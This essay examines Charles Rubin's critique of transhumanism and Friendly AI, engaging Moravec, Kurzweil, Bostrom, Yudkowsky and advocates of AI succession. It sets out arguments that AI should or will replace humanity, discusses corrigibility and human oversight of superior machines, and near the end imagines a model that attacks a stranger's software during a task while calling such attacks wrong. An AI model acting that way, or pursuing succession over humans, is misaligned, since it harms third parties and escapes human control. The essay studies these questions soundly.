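# Charles T. Rubin's critique of transhumanism and artificial intelligence

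## Charles Rubin and the thinkers he opposes

Charles T. Rubin is an American political scientist who writes about people who hope to redesign the human race or see machines replace it. He joined Duquesne University, a Catholic university in Pittsburgh, in 1987 and is now professor emeritus in political philosophy, according to Hudson Political Studies. He mainly criticises transhumanism, the movement that favours using technology to overcome the limits of human bodies and minds. Its bolder members look forward to posthumans, beings descended from or made by humans but so different in their abilities that the word "human" may no longer fit them. Rubin argues that this hope amounts to a wish for human extinction.

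Rubin came to the subject from environmental politics. *The Green Crusade* (1994) attacked the scientific and political claims of popular environmentalist writers. In spring 2003, he wrote for the first issue of The New Atlantis, an American journal of technology and society. The issue also included an essay on biotechnology by Leon Kass, the physician and ethicist who then chaired the President's Council on Bioethics. The journal has since published much of Rubin's work on transhumanism, and in 2009 he and Ari Schulman founded its blog Futurisms. The religious magazine First Things recommended the blog in *Critiquing the Project to Reengineer Humanity* (2009). It called the futurists a fringe group, but quoted the founders' reason for writing about them, which was that they "are not unconnected to the central aims of the modern scientific project". Rubin has kept to that view, and studies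 a small number of enthusiasts because he thinks they take to its conclusion something already present in ordinary science and medicine.

His main texts on the subject are these:

- 2003: *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, on the project of replacing humans with machines
- 2004: *Man or Machine?*, on "superior performance"
- 2005: *Daedalus and Icarus Revisited*, on an argument about science from the 1920s
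- 2006: *The Rhetoric of Extinction*, on transhumanists who have given up on humanity
- 2008: *What Is the Good of Transhumanism?*, and an essay on human dignity for the President's Council on Bioethics
- 2011: *Machine Morality and Human Responsibility*, on Friendly AI, the attempt to design machines that want to benefit humans
- 2014: *Eclipse of Man*, his book on where the wish to surpass humanity came from
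- 2019: *Robotic Souls*, on robots that look and act like people
- 2024: *Virtual Reality Reboots History*, a review essay on a proposal to let everyone live in a virtual world of their choosing

The 2024 essay is the newest of his pieces in The New Atlantis' *Mind & Human Nature* listing, which runs to June 2026. In it, Rubin says technological optimists now place the hopes they once had for biotechnology and nanotechnology in artificial intelligence and robotics. He makes his old complaint that few of them show a serious understanding of politics or of where their own ideals come from.

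### The case for replacement

The 2003 essay opens with the case for replacement, which Rubin assembles from his opponents' books before he answers it. The argument is roughly that organised systems have been evolving at a quickening pace since the Big Bang, and that computing power has also grown faster and faster while its price has fallen. On this view, the human brain is a large but finite electro-chemical machine that obeys the laws of physics, so science can in principle understand and duplicate everything it does. Once computers match its capacity, they will respond to the world as people do, and we will have the same evidence that a machine is conscious as we have for our neighbours. Brain scanning, meanwhile, will let engineers copy particular minds synapse by synapse. Humans will then disappear, some by turning themselves into machines and the rest by losing the competition against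 them, though a few might live on in something like a zoo.

Much of this comes from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University who did pioneering work on robots that navigate on their own. His book *Mind Children* (1988) predicted a "postbiological" world in which the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". He meant the comparison to children fairly seriously. In a remark preserved by Elon University, he said that we evolved for villages of a couple of hundred people, and that one answer to modern life is to "build new children who are properly suited for the new conditions".

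In *After Life*, an article adapted from the book, Moravec (1989) estimated when computers would match the human brain. He began with the retina, the best understood major part of the human nervous system. A million nerve fibres carry its output to the brain, each transmitting about ten results a second, and a computer needs at least 100 instructions to produce one result. The retina therefore does the work of about a billion instructions a second. The whole brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume, so Moravec chose a compromise factor of 10,000 and arrived at 10 trillion instructions a second. He estimated that the price of computing had fallen a thousandfold every twenty years since 1900. If that continued, a supercomputer would match the brain a little after 2010, and a personal computer around 2030.

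Moravec's estimate is crude, but it didn't need to be precise, because at that rate of improvement a tenfold error moves the date by only about seven years. Ordinary graphics cards passed the estimated 10 trillion arithmetic operations a second before 2020, though it is unclear whether that number captures what a brain does.

Copying a particular person takes more than raw computing power. In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, Moravec (1986) described a way to do it in a thought experiment that he regarded as a real prospect. A robot surgeon examines a clump of about 100 neurons in a patient who is awake, writes a program that models the clump, and connects the program to the surrounding tissue. The patient uses a button to switch between the real neurons and the simulation until satisfied that there is no difference. The surgeon then removes the clump and moves on to the next. At the end the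 skull is empty, and the mind is running on a computer with its train of thought unbroken.

Moravec rejected what he called body identity, the view that a person is defined by the stuff of a particular body. He proposed pattern identity instead, the view that a person is defined by a "pattern and process" at work in the head and body, and that whatever supports it is "mere jelly". He compared this pattern to a written message. The sentence "I am not jelly" may appear in thousands of copies of a book, but it is still one message, and it survives until the last copy is gone and everyone has forgotten it.

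Moravec concluded from this that two fresh copies of a mind are one person, so destroying either one immediately would kill nobody. If both live for a year, though, they become two people, because a person is a process as well as a pattern and the two processes have diverged. Killing one would then be murder. Between those cases the loss is a matter of degree, and a recent backup would save most of the person.

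Moravec took it as an "annoying certainty" that superintelligent machines would overtake humans in every area. He did not want to be left out, and he saw moving one's mind into a machine as the way to keep up. But a person could accept pattern identity and still oppose building machines that push humans aside, or could welcome such machines while thinking that no human will ever survive inside one.

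Ray Kurzweil, who invented a text-to-speech reading machine for the blind, emphasises the merger of humans and machines. In *The Human Machine Merger*, he argued that people underestimate the future because they expect the next fifty years to bring fifty years of progress at today's rate, when that much progress will take less than twenty. In Rubin's summary, people over that time live in ever closer contact with machine intelligence until they scan their brains and cross over to it completely: "we will be software." Kurzweil (2005) held in *The Singularity Is Near* that reaching beyond our limits is what makes our species human, so he does not see this change as the end of humanity.

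Rubin is struck less by these predictions than by the fact that the people making them welcome what they predict. In *Beyond Humanity*, the biologist Gregory Paul and the computer scientist Earl Cox put their complaint about human life bluntly: "First we suffer, then we die." Moravec resents having drives that take enormous effort to satisfy and never stay satisfied. Advocates argue that the human body is a poor design because evolution cobbled it together. If humans can now direct evolution, they may as well use the ability, just as people with eyes do not go about blindfolded. And if other species have given way to better competitors, they say, insisting that humans should not is mere prejudice in favour of our own species.

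Rubin uses the name "extinctionists" for people who hold that intelligent machines will and should replace humans. Few of them would call themselves that. Paul and Cox wrote that only humanity's "physical existence as a biological life form" would end. Whether the name is accurate depends on pattern identity, Moravec's view of what a person is. If he is right, people who transfer their minds to machines survive and have not gone extinct. The name would still be accurate if the machines that replaced humans had never been people.

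### Who defends replacement now

In 2003 Rubin had to explain why a few visionaries were worth a reader's time. Their view now has defenders among prominent AI researchers. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning (training machines by reward), gave a four-step argument in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that no authority speaks for humanity as a whole or could impose one view of how the world should run, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time. He concluded that succession to AI or to AI-augmented humans is inevitable.

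All four steps concern what will happen, not whether it would be good. Sutton treated the second question as partly a matter of attitude, since people can regard the machines as offspring and take pride in them, or as strangers and be horrified. Moravec's mind children are plainly recognisable here, as is the claim that if "we" hold back then "they" will go ahead, which Rubin listed in 2003 among the arguments for necessity.

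Daniel Faggella, an entrepreneur, says outright that the aim of advanced AI should be a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and valuable that one would gladly let it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life. He hosted a symposium on the idea in San Francisco in June 2025.

Transhumanism does not necessarily involve a belief in technological succession, though critics often treat the two as the same. Compact's *Big Tech's War on Human Achievement*, for example, attributes to AI entrepreneurs "the ideology of technological succession, or transhumanism". Many transhumanists want existing people to live longer and better, and regard being supplanted as a disaster. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, one of the movement's best-known defenders, made avoiding human extinction a precondition of the whole transhumanist project. John Harris, in *Enhancing Evolution* (2007), defended enhancement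 as more of what we already do with books, spectacles and pacemakers. Rubin (2008), reviewing the book, complained that Harris wanted to persuade readers that redesigning ourselves "is really no big deal".

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is somewhere between these camps. Boyd (2026), in *Offloading Ourselves*, the founding document of a council on AI ethics at the American Enterprise Institute, points to Altman's enthusiasm for "the merge" of humans with machines and to Merge Labs, the company he co-founded to bring it about. Boyd summarizes the outlook as "if you can't beat 'em, join 'em", which was also Moravec's reasoning in 1986. Merging is meant to let humans keep up with machines. Whether it would do so again depends on pattern identity, or at least on how much of a person can change before they become someone else. Rubin's charge of extinction therefore applies directly to Faggella.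 To apply to Altman or Kurzweil, it needs the further argument that the result of the merger is no longer us, and it needs still more argument to apply to Harris or Bostrom.

### Rubin among the bioconservatives

Reviewers usually group Rubin with the bioconservatives, critics who hold that technology should not substantially alter human nature or the human condition. Their most quoted phrase is the title of Leon Kass's 1997 essay against human cloning, *The Wisdom of Repugnance*. Some acts, such as incest or eating human flesh, horrify nearly everyone, though few people could fully justify their horror by argument. Kass proposed that in crucial cases revulsion expresses a wisdom that reason cannot fully put into words, so those who would override it should have to justify themselves.

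He also conceded that revulsion is not an argument, and that people now calmly accept some things that once repelled them. This weakens his position somewhat, since we cannot tell from revulsion alone whether something new will turn out to be one of those things. On Boyd's moderate reading, such reactions "may provoke more than they prove" and are a reason to stop and think.

In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), Francis Fukuyama made the political argument that equal rights depend on a belief that all people share a human essence that outweighs differences of colour, beauty or intelligence. Biotechnology could alter that essence, or give it to some people in a different form from others. Enhanced people might then claim superior rights, and others could not appeal to a common nature in reply. One difficulty with this argument is that "human" has more than one meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia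 of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) points out that the word can refer to a biological species or to the features that give a person moral standing, and that many disputes over enhancement shift between the two meanings. If moral standing rests on, say, the capacity to reason and to suffer, a change in the species need not affect it.

Rubin has a good deal in common with both Kass and Fukuyama. He thinks that love, courage and charity are inseparable from our being finite and mortal, a view close to Kass's, and in *Robotic Souls* he borrows Kass's account of the soul as a living thing's "integrated vital powers". Like Fukuyama, he treats transhumanism as a problem for political philosophy and not only for medical ethics. But he does not argue from disgust. The historian Nathaniel Comfort, reviewing *Eclipse of Man* in *Posthumans' Inhumanity to Man* (2016), grouped him with Kass and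 Fukuyama and summarized his case as "Yuck." Yet later in the review, Comfort describes Rubin as objecting that transhumanists make unlimited possibility their goal and so lose any way to tell a better choice from a worse one, an objection that a reader could accept without feeling disgust.

Rubin doubts nearly every element of the replacement story, from the extrapolated trends to the theory of consciousness, but he does not argue that the machines are impossible. He avoids relying on his doubts because that would mean betting that we already know the limits of human ingenuity, a bet that would have gone badly. In 2019 he noted that most developers had given up on machines that could converse like an educated person, but he thought a humanlike artificial mind might yet prove feasible. Within four years, millions of people were talking to ChatGPT.

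He asks instead what good the posthuman future is supposed to bring, and to whom. By accepting the enthusiasts' forecasts for the sake of argument, he shrewdly makes them defend their values. But to judge their answers, Rubin needs an account of a good human life, and many transhumanists reject his, which stresses finitude and the virtues. His question also assumes that people have a choice. If Sutton is right that succession is inevitable, there is little point in asking whether it is desirable. Rubin's answer in 2003 was that as long as refusing is possible, even if difficult, it makes sense to ask what we would lose by it.

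## Whether a posthuman life would be ours, and whether it would be good

Moravec and Kurzweil invite people to give up their bodies and live on as patterns inside machines. In his 2003 essay in The New Atlantis, Rubin argues that nobody who accepted would survive the change. He also argues that we have no way of knowing whether the new life would be better than the one we have now. This second argument could be right even if he is wrong about survival.

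### The copied self

Rubin starts with Moravec's claim that the body is inessential, because bodies change enormously over a lifetime while people go on feeling that they are themselves. He replies that those changes matter more than Moravec allows. Someone of 45 differs from the teenager they were in what they long for, how they understand the world and what they owe other people, and Rubin thinks all of this depends on having lived in an ageing body. A move into a machine would change far more. The copy would think much faster, so time would feel different to it. It would never need to forget anything, and it would have new senses, talents and interests. Rubin's closest comparison for the copy and the original person is an adult and the baby they used to be. Adults cannot remember being that baby, and have only other people's word that they are the baby in a photograph.

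Rubin also argues that our idea of a good life comes from the kind of creature we are. Even the wishes that make life in a machine attractive, such as perfect health and freedom from death, belong to creatures that fall ill and die. A lemur-like ancestor of ours could hardly have imagined a good human life, and would be terrified if it found itself living one. Rubin thinks we probably have more in common with that ancestor than our machine successors would have with us. Moravec imagined those successors bringing the dead back to life, but this assumes they would have something like the human traits of love or curiosity.

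Rubin argues that a mind copied from a human might not keep anything human in it, even if we have kept a "reptilian brain", as some people believe. He says evolution keeps old parts because it works haphazardly, building new things on top of old ones. Beings who redesign themselves can throw the old parts away, and the enthusiasts have written at length about how bad those parts are.

Moravec came close to agreeing. In a passage that Rubin quotes, he called the transfer of minds only a "temporary defense" against the worst of personal death. To keep up with their competitors, the immortals would have to replace themselves bit by bit until each was a completely changed being, and their old memories would at best be kept in a little-used archive. He thought the main benefit was to "temporarily coddle the sensibility and sentimentality of individual humans". This is a large concession, but it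 is less damaging than Rubin makes it, because if the process took centuries, many people would still prefer it to dying at eighty.

Even if the machines meant well, Rubin thinks we might be unable to tell. The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke held that any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic, and Rubin adds that "any sufficiently advanced benevolence may be indistinguishable from malevolence". A man begging for drug money, for example, may not see the kindness in a refusal. Rubin proposed this rule in a 1996 paper on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence and returned to it in *What is the Good of Transhumanism?* (2008), a chapter in Gordijn and Chadwick's *Medical Enhancement and Posthumanity*.

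Rubin takes a larger example from David Pearce, a co-founder of the World Transhumanist Association. Pearce holds that we ought to abolish suffering in every creature in the cosmos by re-engineering brains. Rubin asks us to imagine a fleet of rescuers with this aim arriving on Earth to rebuild our minds and ecosystems. We would be alarmed, and Pearce would regard our alarm as one more defect left by evolution.

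Rubin's rule is about appearances, though. A dog at the vet's cannot tell benevolence from malevolence either, but the vaccination is still good for the dog. The rule implies that our judgement would be of little use in detecting harm. That is a serious reason not to hand over control, because we might not notice a mistake in time to regain it.

The same ignorance limits Rubin. If human standards cannot measure posthuman life, we cannot call it better or worse than ours. Rubin does not always keep to this. Just after saying that we cannot imagine the machines' motives, he guesses that they might treat us as prey, and that their world might become a war of all against all, partly because Kurzweil expected roughly half of its computing power to go to security.

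Rubin would do better to rely on his argument about the burden of proof. He says that nothing in evolutionary theory obliges us to step aside, so those who want us to must show that what replaces us is superior. This seems right for humanity as a whole, which would be permanently giving up something it knows to be good for something it cannot assess. The argument is much weaker for a dying person, who is about to lose the known good anyway. In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom (2003) argued for moving quickly because 150,000 people die every day without having had the chance to become posthuman.

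### Growing up

Rubin's comparison with the baby also helps his opponents, because few adults regret having grown up. Bostrom (2008) argues in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* that if an infant can remain the same person while becoming an adult, then an adult could remain the same person while becoming posthuman, provided that the change was no more profound. A test of identity strict enough to rule this out would also mean that the infant did not survive becoming an adult, and nobody thinks growing up is a misfortune.

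Rubin could reply that an infant has hardly any life to lose, with no promises to keep and no work to finish. Children also grow up among adults who know what adulthood is like, whereas nobody knows what being posthuman is like. Adults' contentment is also weak evidence that growing up is good, since they judge by adult standards. A posthuman would presumably approve of being posthuman, whatever it had lost in becoming one.

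Bostrom allows for some of these losses. He thinks the case for survival is strongest when the changes are gradual and freely chosen, add abilities without removing old ones, and let people keep their memories and many of their relationships. He grants that becoming posthuman might be bad for a man devoted to a wife who dearly wants him to stay human.

Much of the disagreement comes from different uses of the word "posthuman". Bostrom applies it to anyone with at least one general capacity, for health, thought or emotion, that greatly exceeds what any current human could reach without new technology. Someone celebrating a 170th birthday in good health would qualify, and Rubin's argument barely applies to that person. Bostrom compares extending a life to pardoning a prisoner on the eve of execution. The pardon might multiply the prisoner's life expectancy by more than 14,000, but it would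 not turn him into somebody else. Rubin was writing about minds that run as software, with rebuilt senses and no need to forget, and it is much less clear that a person would survive becoming one.

Bostrom had defended venturing that far in 2003, and Rubin answered him in the 2008 chapter. Bostrom borrowed the philosopher David Lewis's theory that something is a value for you if you would want to want it once you were perfectly acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as possible. On this theory, some posthuman goods might already be values for us even though we cannot yet appreciate them, and people could find out by exploring gradually. But to become perfectly acquainted with a thought too big for any human brain, you would need a different brain, and Rubin would ask whether the resulting judgment was still yours.

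Bostrom also wrote that preserving personal identity "is not everything". People care about things other than themselves, and someone might be content for parts of themselves to flourish in a being who no longer counted as the same person. Future people might also have better lives as posthumans, which would be a reason to favour that future even if none of us could join them. He condemned outright the idea of killing the present population to make room for posthumans.

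This reply creates a problem for transhumanists. *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* argues that wanting to survive as a posthuman makes sense only if personal survival matters, as most people assume. But transhumanists defend uploading by treating identity as a matter of patterns, and the philosopher Derek Parfit holds that on this revisionary view, survival is not what matters. Bostrom can accept this and point to other things worth caring about, but accepting it is harder for anyone who promises immortality.

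Rubin objects that a posthuman life may be "worthwhile" by a standard we cannot now understand, so that we have to take its worth on faith. He thinks Bostrom tacitly admits this by comparing becoming posthuman to the Christian idea of souls entering heaven after purification. That reading is a stretch, because Bostrom was asking whether the purified soul would be the same person, not why anyone should believe in heaven.

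Bostrom's own reason for optimism is that possible posthuman lives vastly outnumber possible human ones, so it would be odd if all the best lives fell within the human range. He compares us to a tribe in a narrow valley. A sage who has climbed the ridge tells them about plains, forests and the sea, and they reasonably expect to find valuable things there. They should also expect swamps, and Bostrom agrees that some posthuman lives would be wretched. He claims only that some would be very good, which Rubin's argument cannot refute. But the sage came back and described what he had seen in words the tribe knew. Someone who became radically posthuman might not be able to do that.

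A person can share Rubin's doubts about posthuman life without sharing his politics. Vaccari (2019), in *Why Should We Become Posthuman*, concluded that posthumanity is an unintelligible concept with "no moral force", but endorsed a more modest debate about human enhancement.

### From long life to "everything is permitted"

Most of Rubin's 2008 chapter concerns the movement's public statements, chiefly Bostrom's *Transhumanist FAQ* and Max More's *Principles of Extropy*. These statements begin with aims that few people would dispute, such as health, happiness and long life. Rubin argues that transhumanists cannot keep the ordinary meanings of these words. A brain implant that lets a paralysed person move restores health, but once most people have implants for other purposes, not having one may count as a disability. For Pearce, happiness is a state of the brain, so it makes no essential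 difference whether it comes from loving a person or from a computer program that stimulates the right nerves.

Rubin says that transhumanists have no fixed idea of a good life left, so they fall back on choice and diversity. People may redesign themselves as they please and must let others do the same. He doubts that this tolerance would outlast the humans who agreed to it. In his view, compassion is good because we suffer in separate bodies, and we admire the wish to be a better person because becoming one is hard. Without those conditions, nobody can say whether posthumans would respect our choices any more than we respect those of our pets. In the FAQ, Bostrom tries to reassure readers by pointing out that the tallest nine-tenths of the population could kill or enslave the shortest tenth, but do not. Rubin finds this bizarre, partly because parents already give short children growth hormone.

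Rubin thinks humanity could disappear through free choices, even if posthumans were tolerant. Bostrom expected a continuum of people enhanced in different ways and to different degrees. Rubin compares this to television in the United States at the time. Relatively few people had a big plasma screen and the widest choice of cable channels, and others had something more modest. Yet nearly everyone had a television, and only a tiny fraction of those without one were holding out on principle. Each household chose freely, but together their choices made non-viewers an isolated minority.

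As prices fell, enhancement could spread in the same way, and faster if people needed it to compete. Parents might not be free to refuse it for long. According to Bostrom's FAQ, parents have a moral responsibility to use safe genetic methods for their children's health, but the decision should be left to their conscience except in extreme cases. Rubin points out that failing to provide a necessary blood transfusion can already count as gross neglect, and he can imagine the law coming to treat refusal of a standard genetic modification the same way.

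Rubin's television example is a good argument against the idea that variety among the enhanced will protect the unenhanced, but it does not show that humanity would go extinct. Vaccination also became nearly universal, and vaccinated people are still human. For humanity to disappear, people would have to keep upgrading, and Rubin relies on competition and the transhumanist ideal of "perpetual progress" to make them do so. But just as many viewers never bought a plasma screen, some people might stop at good health and a sharper memory.

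Rubin's final charge is nihilism. Max More holds that rational thinkers accept no final intellectual authority and keep re-examining even their own standards. Rubin infers that only the individual's will remains to guide choice, and that the good of transhumanism is ultimately that "everything is permitted". This doesn't follow, since scientists hold every theory open to revision and still reject most theories. The charge fits Pearce even less, because he has a definite standard, that suffering is bad and happiness good, and would apply it to all of nature. Rubin's real objection to him is that this standard is wrong. The charge is stronger against those who make free choice the highest value, because they have trouble explaining why one freely chosen redesign is better than another.

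He also argues that transhumanists cannot consistently offer anyone a choice. If the brain is a machine that obeys physics, a decision to accept enhancement is the calculable result of the brain's earlier state, and no free "I" makes it. Pearce wrote that cats are not at fault for torturing mice and that, given the equations of physics, Nazis are not at fault for persecuting Jews, though he added that this was no reason to let them continue. In a footnote, Rubin concedes that the problem is "not unique to transhumanism".

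That concession greatly weakens the argument. If materialism rules out free choice, it rules out freely choosing to stay human too, so it gives no reason to prefer either course. Many philosophers also think that people choose freely when they act on their own reasons, whether or not physics determines the outcome. Rubin cites attempts to reconcile freedom with materialism by finding room for it within physics itself, which these philosophers consider unnecessary.

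### Rival accounts of dignity

Transhumanists sometimes complained that Rubin and his fellow bloggers at Futurisms did not argue seriously. One quarrel, in The New Atlantis' *Looking for Serious Debate*, began when the transhumanist blogger Michael Anissimov attributed their objections to religion. They answered that they had made no religious arguments. Eliezer Yudkowsky then challenged them to name one bioconservative paper that engaged with "advanced" writers such as Bostrom or More, and one of the bloggers pointed to Rubin's 2008 chapter, which discusses both. According to another post in The New Atlantis, Anissimov credited an essay by Rubin with helping him see a potentially serious problem in transhumanist thinking.

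Munkittrick (2010) made a better complaint in *New Atlantis' Response to Hughes' Problems of Transhumanism*. Rubin had read the transhumanist James Hughes's remark about being "tempted" by enlightened despotism as a sign that transhumanists might welcome a robotic despot. Munkittrick replied that Hughes had rejected despotism in the same essay, and that the bloggers attacked transhumanists without ever disclosing "what the Good is". Rubin's colleague Adam Keiper answered that the bloggers were more like food critics than chefs. That is a reasonable defence of a blog, but Rubin's burden of proof assumes that human life is worth keeping, so he in particular needs to say why.

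In *Human Dignity and the Future of Man*, an essay for the President's Council on Bioethics' *Human Dignity and Bioethics* (2008), Rubin observes that transhumanists see themselves as defenders of human dignity, which they think lies in our refusal to accept natural limits. Rubin thinks this idea defeats itself, because people who earn respect by escaping what they are must have little respect for what they are. He adds that if there is nothing special about humans, as transhumanists also like to say, our striving looks no nobler than the growth of bacteria in a dish.

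For Rubin, dignity means giving people their due. We owe everyone something simply for being human, and beyond that people deserve more or less regard depending on how they act within real relationships and institutions. His test case is a man known as Cat Man, who had himself tattooed and surgically altered to look like a cat. Rubin would let him do it but would not respect him for it. Rubin admits that people judge one another by appearances and may honour the wrong things. His account also faces the difficulty that an enhanced person could still deserve regard for being generous and keeping promises. It is a much stronger objection to people who treat self-invention as an achievement in itself than to those who simply want to live longer.

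Bostrom's essay *Dignity and Enhancement*, in the same volume, distinguishes the equal moral status of persons from "Dignity as a Quality", an excellence that people have in different degrees. He draws on the philosopher Aurel Kolnai, who associated this quality with composure, restraint and a serenity that quietly defies the world. Even a cat or a landscape can have it. Bostrom argues that improving people's self-control might raise their dignity, while greatly increasing their empathy might lower it by disturbing their composure. He asks how much dignity there is in watching television for four or five hours a day, and suggests that our dignity may have more room to increase than to decrease.

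Bostrom then imagines a "plastic world", whose superintelligent inhabitants can remake themselves and their surroundings almost at will. Having dealt with most urgent moral problems, they could attend to "quiet values", such as the dignity of a redwood forest. They would limit their power out of respect for such things, and he calls this restraint a "dignity of the strong".

In his *Commentary on Bostrom*, Rubin turns Kolnai's view of dignity against Bostrom. Kolnai thought it more important to be able to endure what one gets than to get what one likes. He saw the refusal to bear the tension between how things are and how they ought to be as the core of indignity, and beings who can change whatever they dislike never need to bear that tension. Rubin also doubts that such beings would restrain themselves. Merciful kings and conquerors held back because of religious obligations or the prudent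 thought that their luck might turn. When machines made hard physical work unnecessary, most people did not take up rigorous exercise instead. George Orwell had predicted that a mechanised society would produce "little fat men".

Rubin reads Kolnai well but Bostrom less carefully. Bostrom himself quotes Kolnai's remark about indignity and asks whether dignity would still have a point in a perfected world. He also says its inhabitants would constrain one another, since nobody could simply command another's love or respect. Living among equals, they would therefore keep some of the prudent reasons for restraint that Rubin thinks they would lack. Rubin also describes Bostrom's posthumans as having "no convictions but only a fluid network of revisable beliefs", but Bostrom wrote those words in a discussion of modern culture, as an example of how a person might lose autonomy.

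Bostrom concedes that the strong might not restrain themselves. He says in a footnote that it is difficult to predict whether anyone would heed the quiet values, and claims only that an ideal moral agent would. According to one of Rubin's co-bloggers at The New Atlantis, Bostrom declined an opportunity to respond to the commentary.

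## Friendly AI and human responsibility

Rubin doubted that Bostrom's all-powerful posthumans would restrain themselves. In *Machine Morality and Human Responsibility* (2011), an essay for The New Atlantis, he responded to some writers on AI who hoped to design restraint into powerful machines. He criticized Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the non-profit Singularity Institute, who had proposed a design for machines that might become far more intelligent than people. He also criticized *Moral Machines* (2008), in which the ethicist Wendell Wallach and the philosopher Colin Allen asked how robots could learn right from wrong.

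*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) describes a Friendly AI as one that does what people ask as long as nobody else gets hurt, and that causes no involuntary pain or death. Yudkowsky meant this only as a rough sketch. Most of the document is about what he called architecture, the machinery by which an AI would learn what friendliness is and correct its own mistakes.

Yudkowsky's main device was to make the AI unsure of its own goal. An AI that was certain of its goal would resist any change to it, because a changed AI would be less likely to achieve it. Yudkowsky's AI would treat friendliness as a fact that it knows imperfectly, and its programmers' remarks as evidence about that fact. He imagines 100,000 cases in which the AI thinks an action 90% likely to be friendly. In 72,000 of them the action is friendly and the programmer says so, and in 100 it is unfriendly but the programmer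 approves by mistake. Approval therefore raises the probability that the action is friendly to 72,000 out of 72,100, or 99.86%. Correct objections outnumber mistaken ones by 9,000 to 9, so an objection makes the AI 99.9% sure that the action is unfriendly. The AI has a reason to want the programmer's remark because a single objection is enough to reverse its opinion.

Wallach and Allen also avoided writing down a moral code. Rubin reports that they knew philosophers do not widely agree on any single moral system, and that they doubted rules or virtues would work as a basis for programming. They preferred to model how people develop morally.

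### Whose morality the machine would learn

Rubin objects that a machine taught by people will also learn their disagreements. Programmers are no more likely than anyone else to have taken an ethics course, and they presumably picked up their moral views as everyone does, by growing up in a society. Their machine would be as confused about ethics as people are, though it would think faster. Rubin thinks this is too low a standard for something that might one day manage the economy and plan military defences.

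This is a good objection to a machine that copies its teachers' answers, but Yudkowsky had tried to avoid that design. He wanted the AI to learn what caused the answers and to discard whatever came only from a programmer's personality. He imagined combining the preferences of all humans. Selfish wishes would largely cancel out, because each person favours someone different, while wishes for fair treatment would reinforce one another. Once the AI had matured, its programmers' morality would count for no more than anyone else's. Rubin quotes a question from Yudkowsky's list, "Who are you to decide what 'Friendliness' is?", but leaves out the answer, which begins "Absolutely nobody!"

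In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) returns to the question of whose values should count. He imagines a man called Fred who asks for box A because he thinks it has a diamond in it. The diamond is in box B, so in a sense Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky calls this Fred's volition, and proposes that an AI should work out the volition of humanity as a whole. It would estimate what we would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and act where those wishes agree. A clear, strong preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a muddled one held by 60%.

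The programmers would get no extra votes. To test his own fairness, Yudkowsky asked what advice he would give to al-Qaeda terrorists who were building such a machine and sincerely wanted to avoid ruining the future. He thought they should allow for the possibility that they were wrong about morality and include all of humanity in the calculation, so he resolved to do the same.

Rubin does not discuss this proposal, though it had been public for seven years when he wrote. Tarleton (2010) had restated it as an approach to machine ethics a year earlier, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. The omission makes Rubin's case against Yudkowsky look stronger than it is.

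Still, the proposal does not answer the objection. Yudkowsky called his essay obsolete within two days, because he had confused a method for finding out what humanity wants with a description of a pleasant world to live in. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists two main problems: such a system would be very hard to build, and human values may not converge. The second problem extends Rubin's objection from a few programmers to the whole species. Yudkowsky wanted the attempt to fail visibly and safely if humanity's wishes proved too chaotic, which might prevent a disaster but would leave us without a Friendly AI.

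### Judging a machine by what it does

Yudkowsky defined friendliness by outward behaviour and did not require the AI to have the feelings that make humans friendly. Rubin compares this to a robot's smile, which need not come about the way ours does. But then someone has to decide which behaviour is friendly, a question Yudkowsky had hoped to leave open.

Yudkowsky thought that people could recognise friendliness without a perfect definition. Hardly anyone confuses a computer mouse with a keyboard, even though a clever arguer might make a description of the mouse fit the keyboard. Nearly everyone agrees that an AI should not wipe out humanity, which gives designers at least one definite goal. Rubin accepts this goal but doubts that it would be enough to guide a machine's everyday decisions.

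His colleagues Adam Keiper and Ari Schulman gave an example of such a decision in a companion essay, *The Problem with 'Friendly' Artificial Intelligence*, in which a child asks a babysitting robot for ice cream. Saying yes seems right because ice cream causes no involuntary pain, but too much fat and sugar is bad for children, and so is too little fat. The answer may also depend on whether the child has eaten dinner or is terribly sad. If the child starts eating without permission, the robot must decide whether to step in and how much force it may use. Keiper and Schulman conclude that the robot would have to settle open questions in medicine, child psychology and parenting before it could guarantee the child's wellbeing. On The New Atlantis's Futurisms blog, Schulman called a sentient, autonomous being that is guaranteed to act friendly "a technical impossibility".

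This argument depends mostly on the word "guaranteed". Human babysitters deal with ice cream every day without having settled any of these questions, and a robot could telephone the parents. Yudkowsky did describe a perfectly Friendly AI, but as an ideal to think about before considering what was feasible, and he wrote that the risk "cannot be eliminated". Keiper and Schulman's other case is harder. An armed robot sees a man about to shoot someone and has a split second to kill him or let him fire. It has no time to ask anyone, and the right choice may depend on whether the gunman is a police officer.

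A machine could also fail in a way that has little to do with moral disagreement. For example, a model might attack a stranger's software project while carrying out a task, but call such an attack harmful when someone asks about it separately.

Such a case would support Rubin's critique in one way, because a machine that gives the accepted moral answer may still not act on it. But it would also suggest that he misidentified the main difficulty. People can see that the attack is wrong without solving ethics, and the model's behaviour, not its answers, would reveal the problem.

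### If the machine were wiser than us

Rubin argues that if designers did build a machine with better moral judgement than ours, we would be like children dealing with an adult, and could not tell its wisdom from its errors. This applies his rule about advanced benevolence to machines that people build on purpose. The machine could show us its reasoning, but a person might need several lifetimes to check what it had computed in a moment. We would have every incentive to defer to it. Rubin enjoys the irony that materialists, who refuse to trust in God's benevolence because the world is so imperfect, would have to put their faith in a computer.

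Yudkowsky had seen much of this problem in 2004. He wanted the AI to be much more cautious about advice we could not understand if the advice was to do something than if it was to stop. He wrote that if our wiser future selves would probably attach a huge value to cheesecake, for reasons that mean nothing to us, that would be a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake but probably a good reason to stop people destroying the cheesecakes we have.

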